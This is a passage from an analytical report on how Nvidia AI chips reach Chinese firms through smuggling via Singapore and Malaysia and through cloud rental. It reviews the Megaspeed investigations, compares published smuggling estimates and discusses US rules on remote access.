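Singapore asked both the United States and Malaysia for records. In November 2026, the ministry complained that Super Micro had given "limited cooperation" and that the Justice Department and the FBI had given little help over the company despite repeated requests since September 2025. This weakens the American complaint that Singapore has been slow to act. US prosecutors were presumably building their own case against people at Super Micro for part of that time, which might explain why they were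 reluctant to share evidence.

### Megaspeed

The February 2025 investigation also covered Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. It was once called 7Road International, a Chinese gaming company with ties to state-backed investors, according to *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance* (Cheong, 2026). Singapore's home affairs ministry said that companies under investigation had bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia. Police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone elsewhere, contrary to declarations made in Singapore.

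The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed earlier, in 2024, and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, according to a joint statement with the Department of Justice (2026). Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the following month. On 24 June 2025, American and Singaporean officials jointly inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang, whom the US statement calls its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the investigation, which is now criminal.

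Alice Huang's position at Megaspeed is disputed. Cheong says she left the company in November 2023, but Singapore's ministry describes her as one of the company's key controllers at the time of the investigation. Police concluded in February 2026 that they lacked the evidence to show she had committed any offence over the server declarations. They also concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role, so they issued her a stern warning and barred her from returning to Singapore. The finding on the declarations does not exonerate her, because the authorities cited the limited information they had received from abroad, as Koh (2026) reported in *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police*.

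Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed and six people. None of the six has been in the country since the investigation began, so even strong evidence might not lead to a trial soon.

Megaspeed became widely known in late 2026, and several official statements followed within weeks. On 23 November 2026 the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, its blacklist of companies that need a licence for American goods. Three of the seven are in Singapore, three in Malaysia and one in Thailand, and the department will normally refuse their applications. According to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), the rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not state that any diversion occurred.

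Press reports allege more than either government has. The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Li Ming, the defendant in the Singapore fraud case, was deeply involved in Megaspeed's activities and took part in its major business decisions. It said Li was central to a group of firms, including Megaspeed, that supplied Chinese customers with computing capacity, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Chinese National Linked To Nvidia Chip Network* (2026).

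If the report is accurate, it links Singapore's main prosecution to a much larger buyer. In describing the charges, police have tied Li only to Luxuriate Your Life, and the home affairs ministry's statement on Megaspeed does not mention Li. "Computing capacity" is also ambiguous, since the customers could have received smuggled servers or rented servers that stayed in Malaysia.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. On 12 November its chairman and chief executive, Tan Yong Pong, said the company took US export controls "extremely seriously" and had cooperated with American inspections. Tan announced that a US law firm would count all of Megaspeed's GPUs and review its compliance with export controls.

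A full count would be useful, because a chip still in its data centre has not gone to China. Because the New York case involved dummy servers, the lawyers would need to confirm that the machines work and check the numbers against Nvidia's or the server maker's sales records. They would still learn little from an inventory about who had been renting the chips.

### Malaysia's permit rule and investigation

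Malaysia changed its rules before it had a public case. Since 14 July 2025, companies have needed a permit from the trade ministry (MITI) to export high-performance AI chips of American origin or ship them through Malaysia to another country. They must also give at least 30 days' notice. The ministry acted under the Strategic Trade Act of 2010 while it considered adding the chips to its permanent list of controlled goods.

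The permit rule lets Malaysia prosecute people for moving the chips without a permit, whereas Singapore's fraud charges require showing that a supplier was deceived. But the rule came too late for most of the shipments that US prosecutors have described. In the Tampa case, the alleged exports through Malaysia ended in January 2025, and the Earthmade purchases date from 2023 and 2024. Nvidia had also stopped selling to Megaspeed a month before the rule took effect.

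This matters for the investigation that Malaysia announced on 13 November 2026. MITI said it was working with customs to find out whether Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, had re-exported any of the chips it imported and, if so, whether that was legal. If Speedmatrix sent chips abroad in early 2025, it would not have needed the new permit, though it could still have broken other rules, such as those on customs declarations. Exports after 14 July 2025 would be easier to prosecute.

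MITI also said it had never cleared either company (AsiaOne, 2026, *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix*). A deputy minister told parliament on 19 November that Malaysia would review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, with help from customs and enforcement agencies (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). These announcements concern investigations and reviews, not charges under the permit rule. So far Malaysia has offered less evidence than Singapore about what happened to the servers, even though it is best placed to know whether they left.

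Malaysia has a lot to lose from being too lax or too strict in policing chip smuggling, because its data centre industry depends on American chips and some of the industry's biggest users are Chinese, including ByteDance. Banking executives said about half of all financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled by mid-November, according to Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*.

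### Enforcing American rules

Both governments say they oppose the use of their territory to evade US controls, but they have turned that position into law differently. Singapore expects companies to take foreign export controls into account and prosecutes them if they break its own laws. The day after the US blacklisted Megaspeed, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore was focusing on whether the company had breached "any Singapore laws", according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). Malaysia's permit rule applies specifically to chips of American origin, so it brings part of the US concern into Malaysian law, though Malaysia decides who gets a permit.

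In its November 2026 rule, the US Bureau of Industry and Security said it would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and consider penalties such as import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower status in the US export control system. It did not say that Singapore or Malaysia tolerates evasion. Singapore's policy of leaving the enforcement of US controls to the United States will be harder to maintain if Washington sees it as tolerating evasion, and Malaysia may have to show that its permit rule leads to seizures or prosecutions.

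## How much computing power reaches Chinese firms by smuggling and by rental?

Patel's figure of 200,000 to 300,000 GPUs routed to China in 2024 is higher than the central estimates of two research groups that have tried to measure smuggling, but it falls within both groups' ranges. Renting may well have given Chinese companies more computing power than smuggling did, though there is much less evidence on rental.

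### Patel's number in dollars

At the US server prices Patel gave Fridman, and with eight GPUs to a server, the GPUs in his estimate would cost $6 billion to $9.4 billion. The top of that range is just under the $10 billion he agreed nobody could smuggle. At the $300,000 he said a server sold for in China, the same GPUs would sell for $7.5 billion to $11.25 billion, which goes over that limit. The contradiction is minor, since $10 billion was a round number that came up in conversation and some of the chips were surely older and cheaper. Still, his estimate was close to the largest trade he thought anyone could hide.

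### Other estimates of smuggling

The best-known estimate of smuggling in 2024 comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The paper simulates two routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers and send them on. In the other, working cloud companies buy in bulk and re-export part of what they buy. The simulation was run many times with different guesses about the number of fronts and the size of orders. The results ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000.

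CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' stated stock implied around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, although CNAS calls this data "patchy and likely unreliable".

Epoch AI's April 2026 estimate of chip smuggling in 2024 and 2025 uses two methods. For the export side, Epoch listed alleged cases, discounted them for claims that might be false or exaggerated, and scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling. For the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each might sell in a year. For 2024, it assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips.

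The estimate based on export-side evidence had a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents over 2024 and 2025, and the estimate based on Chinese-side evidence had a median of about 700,000. H100-equivalents measure chips by how many 8-bit operations they can do per second relative to an H100. Combining the two estimates gave 660,000. In actual chips, the central estimates were 169,000 for 2024 and 280,000 for 2025.

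The detection rate is the weakest input to Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists had found about a quarter of the smuggled chips, partly because detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud are around 25 and 33 per cent. Chip smuggling may not resemble either. Epoch AI also treated rates of 10 and 80 per cent as possible. If 100,000 smuggled chips had been found, the true total would be a million at 10 per cent and 125,000 at 80 per cent.

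The two groups' results are not fully independent, because Epoch AI based its dealer calculation on CNAS's work and both used some of the same press reports. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at ChinaTalk, also started from CNAS's figure when he estimated 216,000 chips for 2025. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* put smuggling in 2024 at only "tens of thousands" of high-performance GPUs.

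| Estimate | Period | Method | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | 2024 | Not stated | None | 200,000–300,000 GPUs |
| CNAS | 2024 | Simulation of two smuggling routes | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | Alleged diversions blended with dealer sales | 169,000 chips | 66,000–440,000 |
| Zakaria | 2025 | Projection from the CNAS figure | 216,000 chips | 123,000–388,000 |
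| Epoch AI | 2025 | Alleged diversions blended with dealer sales | 280,000 chips | 110,000–751,000 |

The Financial Times reported in 2025 that smugglers had moved more than $1 billion of chips into China between April and July, while the H20 was banned. Epoch AI converts this to about 24,000 chips, many of them Blackwells. At that pace, smugglers would move just under 100,000 chips in a year. This is well below the central estimates for 2025, but reporters could count only the sales they could trace.

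Epoch AI's figures also cast doubt on the $10 billion limit. Epoch AI estimated that the $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro case held about 80,000 GPUs, or roughly $31,000 per GPU. At that price, its central estimate for 2025 comes to nearly $9 billion and the top of its range to more than $20 billion.

Only one of these efforts, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* series, looks at Malaysia separately. In September 2026, Epoch AI compared customs records and found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap if smugglers lie about the goods when they leave Malaysia but not when they reach China, where selling the chips is legal. The gap could also have innocent causes, such as the two countries classifying the same goods differently.

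If the whole $3.2 billion gap were smuggled AI servers at the price Patel gives for China, it would represent about 85,000 GPUs over two years. That is less than a fifth of Epoch AI's central estimate for all routes, so either most smuggled chips took other routes or many never appeared in these records.

### Court cases and official figures

Court cases account for far fewer chips. US prosecutors specifically say that very roughly 30,000 went to China or that smugglers sent them towards it. This total includes Earthmade's chips but only $510 million of the Super Micro servers, with dollar values converted into GPUs where necessary. Adding the rest of the Super Micro servers would bring the total to over 90,000, and Singapore's fraud case could add about 15,000 more, though nobody has shown in court where those went.

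Cases that prosecutors prove set a minimum for the total. Allegations don't quite set one, because some may be false and some of the goods may never have arrived. Epoch AI gives this caveat about its own list of alleged diversions, which totals almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, but still thinks the true figure is almost certainly higher.

Megaspeed, which nobody has charged with smuggling, accounts for over a third of that list. Its entry is based on the gap between the 136,000 GPUs it reportedly imported and the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia counted at its sites. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, also said its own findings almost certainly understated diversion because it had looked at only six months of government records.

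The US government does not appear to have published a total of its own. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses hope that Washington has a credible secret estimate of China's computing power. In August 2026, two senators introduced a bill that would require a yearly assessment of that computing power and of attempts to evade the controls, according to IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026).

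### Training a model in Malaysia

In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. The Wall Street Journal first reported the trip, and Fortune (2025) reported that Malaysia's government was checking the report.

The company had used the same Malaysian data centre before, and its Singapore subsidiary had signed the rental agreement. As Singapore tightened its scrutiny of AI exports, the data centre asked the company to register a business in Malaysia instead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives*.

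When a Chinese company trains a model on chips rented abroad, the result is a file of parameters, the numbers that determine the model's output. A model the size of DeepSeek's, with more than 600 billion parameters, takes up a little over 600 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so it fits on an ordinary hard drive. Once the file is in China, the company can run the model on chips it is allowed to own, such as H20s, so renting abroad makes those chips more useful.

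Until November 2026, US rules generally allowed cloud providers to rent computing power to Chinese firms if they screened customers against sanctions lists and did not serve prohibited uses. Since November 2023, however, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips are going to another country. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* says this requirement stayed in force after the US dropped the AI diffusion rule.

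So ByteDance could rent H100s from a Malaysian cloud company, but its own Malaysian subsidiary could not buy them without a US licence. If Patel meant restricted chips bought after November 2023 when he said ByteDance "also buy a bunch", the purchases could have broken US law even if the chips never reached China. BIS (2026) restated the licence requirement in May 2026, but did not order data centres to stop using chips they already had.

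### ByteDance and the size of the rental market

ByteDance was reportedly using 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia in March 2026. These have about as much computing power as 90,000 H100s, at the conversion rate implied by Epoch AI's figures. If each chip draws around two kilowatts including cooling, together they need about 70 megawatts. Patel had predicted more than a gigawatt of data centre capacity in Malaysia for 2025, "mostly ByteDance". The chips would use only about 7% of a gigawatt, but both figures could be right, because ByteDance may use several sites and developers often build capacity before the chips arrive.

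ByteDance's rentals elsewhere seem to be much larger. Patel told Fridman that ByteDance was Oracle's biggest GPU customer and, he thought, Google's second biggest, and that it also rented from many of about 60 newer cloud companies. He said ByteDance used its 500,000-plus GPUs mostly as Meta uses its own, for tasks such as choosing what TikTok users see next. At least in early 2025, therefore, only some of them should be counted as capacity for training rivals to American models.

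Estimates for Chinese companies as a whole are rough. Zakaria counted about 2.7 million H100-equivalents available to them, including smuggled chips and Western cloud services. A colleague at ChinaTalk then estimated that China's AI workloads would require 2.8 million, but admitted to a good deal of "vibes-based guessing".

Epoch AI's comparisons imply that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal imports and its own production by the end of 2025. Subtracting these from Zakaria's total, along with an estimated 450,000 to 660,000 for smuggling, leaves about 800,000 to 1.1 million rented through Western cloud providers. This estimate combines two groups' methods and perhaps different dates, so it could easily be wrong by hundreds of thousands.

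The result isn't absurd, though. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available for commercial rental. Chinese companies would need to rent roughly a tenth of those.

### Attempts to restrict rental

For nearly twenty years, cloud companies have worked on the understanding that providing computing power is not an export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department require a licence for remote access to controlled goods, though it would not ban rental outright. Officials would first have to find that the use "could pose a serious risk" to US national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*.

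The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. It then went to the Senate banking committee. The advocacy group FDD Action was still campaigning for it in late June, in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), and it does not appear to have become law since. A newer, milder House bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

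The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went ahead without either bill. Its November 2026 rule applies to the chips instead of the cloud service, so the agency could use its existing power over exports. The limit is equal to about 758 H100s rented to Chinese-headquartered companies. It also applies to data centres that exceed it after the chips arrive, and the owner or operator may then need a licence. Providers also have to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers, according to BIS.

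ByteDance's 36,000 Blackwells are more than a hundred times the limit. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, so whether the chips need a licence depends partly on how ByteDance uses them. If Patel was right that ByteDance uses GPUs mainly for recommendations, then ByteDance, the largest Chinese renter he named, could keep much of its capacity. The exemption will also be hard to enforce, because the same GPU can rank videos and train a language model at different times.

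Morrison Foerster points out that the rule counts linked data centres as one. A Chinese company might still spread its rentals across unconnected sites, each below the limit. This would be workable for running a large model but poor for training one, which needs many chips working closely together.

The law on earlier rentals is less settled than it seemed in March, when US authorities reportedly regarded ByteDance's Malaysian chips as lawful. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's statements about the legality of past deployments "significant but contestable". When BIS announced the rule, it gave no estimate of how much computing power Chinese companies rent, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026).

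### The channels compared

2024 is the best year for comparing the four channels, though only three have a usable annual figure. An H20 does about 15 per cent as many operations per second as an H100, and Huawei's Ascend 910B does roughly a third as many as an H100. The conversions below use those ratios.

| Channel | Chips in 2024 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Legal Nvidia sales | About 1 million | About 150,000, if nearly all were H20s |
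| Huawei Ascend 910B | 200,000 made | About 65,000 |
| Smuggling | 140,000–169,000 (central estimates); 200,000–300,000 (Patel) | 103,000–159,000 (central estimates) |
| Rental abroad | No annual figure; ByteDance had over 500,000 GPUs in early 2025, rented and bought | Unknown |

Legal sales brought in several times more chips than smuggling, but the two added similar amounts of raw computing speed. Converting chips to computing speed undervalues the H20 for running models because it ignores memory. CNAS estimated a smaller share for smuggling than this table implies, with a median of 10 per cent of the training capacity China acquired that year and 6 per cent of the capacity for running models. CNAS counted the Huawei chips made in Taiwan, which probably explains part of the difference.

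Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power by the end of 2025, not counting chips rented abroad, and the top of its range is more than half. This is the strongest evidence that the controls are failing, and rental strengthens it. Chinese developers still depend on foreign chips. CNAS had hardware data for 22 notable models developed solely in China by 2025, and only two of them were trained on Chinese chips.

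Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is only about 3 per cent of the global stock, or about what one American lab, xAI, had at the time. Even Zakaria's estimate of 2.7 million, which includes cloud rental, is less than a seventh of the 20 million sold from 2022 to 2025. These comparisons suggest that the controls let through a lot of computing power but still leave Chinese companies with much less than American ones.

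Prices give mixed evidence on how scarce computing power is in China. Epoch AI says smuggled hardware can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which suggests scarcity. But the Financial Times reported in September 2024 that Nvidia chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, so at least some Chinese companies could get computing power easily then.

Patel argued in October 2024 that China could match a leading American lab if Beijing put the country's foreign chips under one company. The smuggled chips alone might now match xAI's stock at the end of 2025. But dealers often sold them in lots of a few hundred to many buyers, and chips scattered like that can't train one very large model.

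Legal sales could soon supply China with more computing power than smuggling does. The January 2026 licensing policy caps shipments of each approved chip to China at half the volume sold for use in the United States, according to the Federal Register. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* cites a CNAS estimate that this would allow about 900,000 H200-equivalents. An H200 is as fast as an H100, so the full allowance would exceed Epoch AI's central estimate for two years of smuggling. Actual sales may be much lower, since Beijing restricted imports of the H20 after Washington allowed its sale again in 2025.
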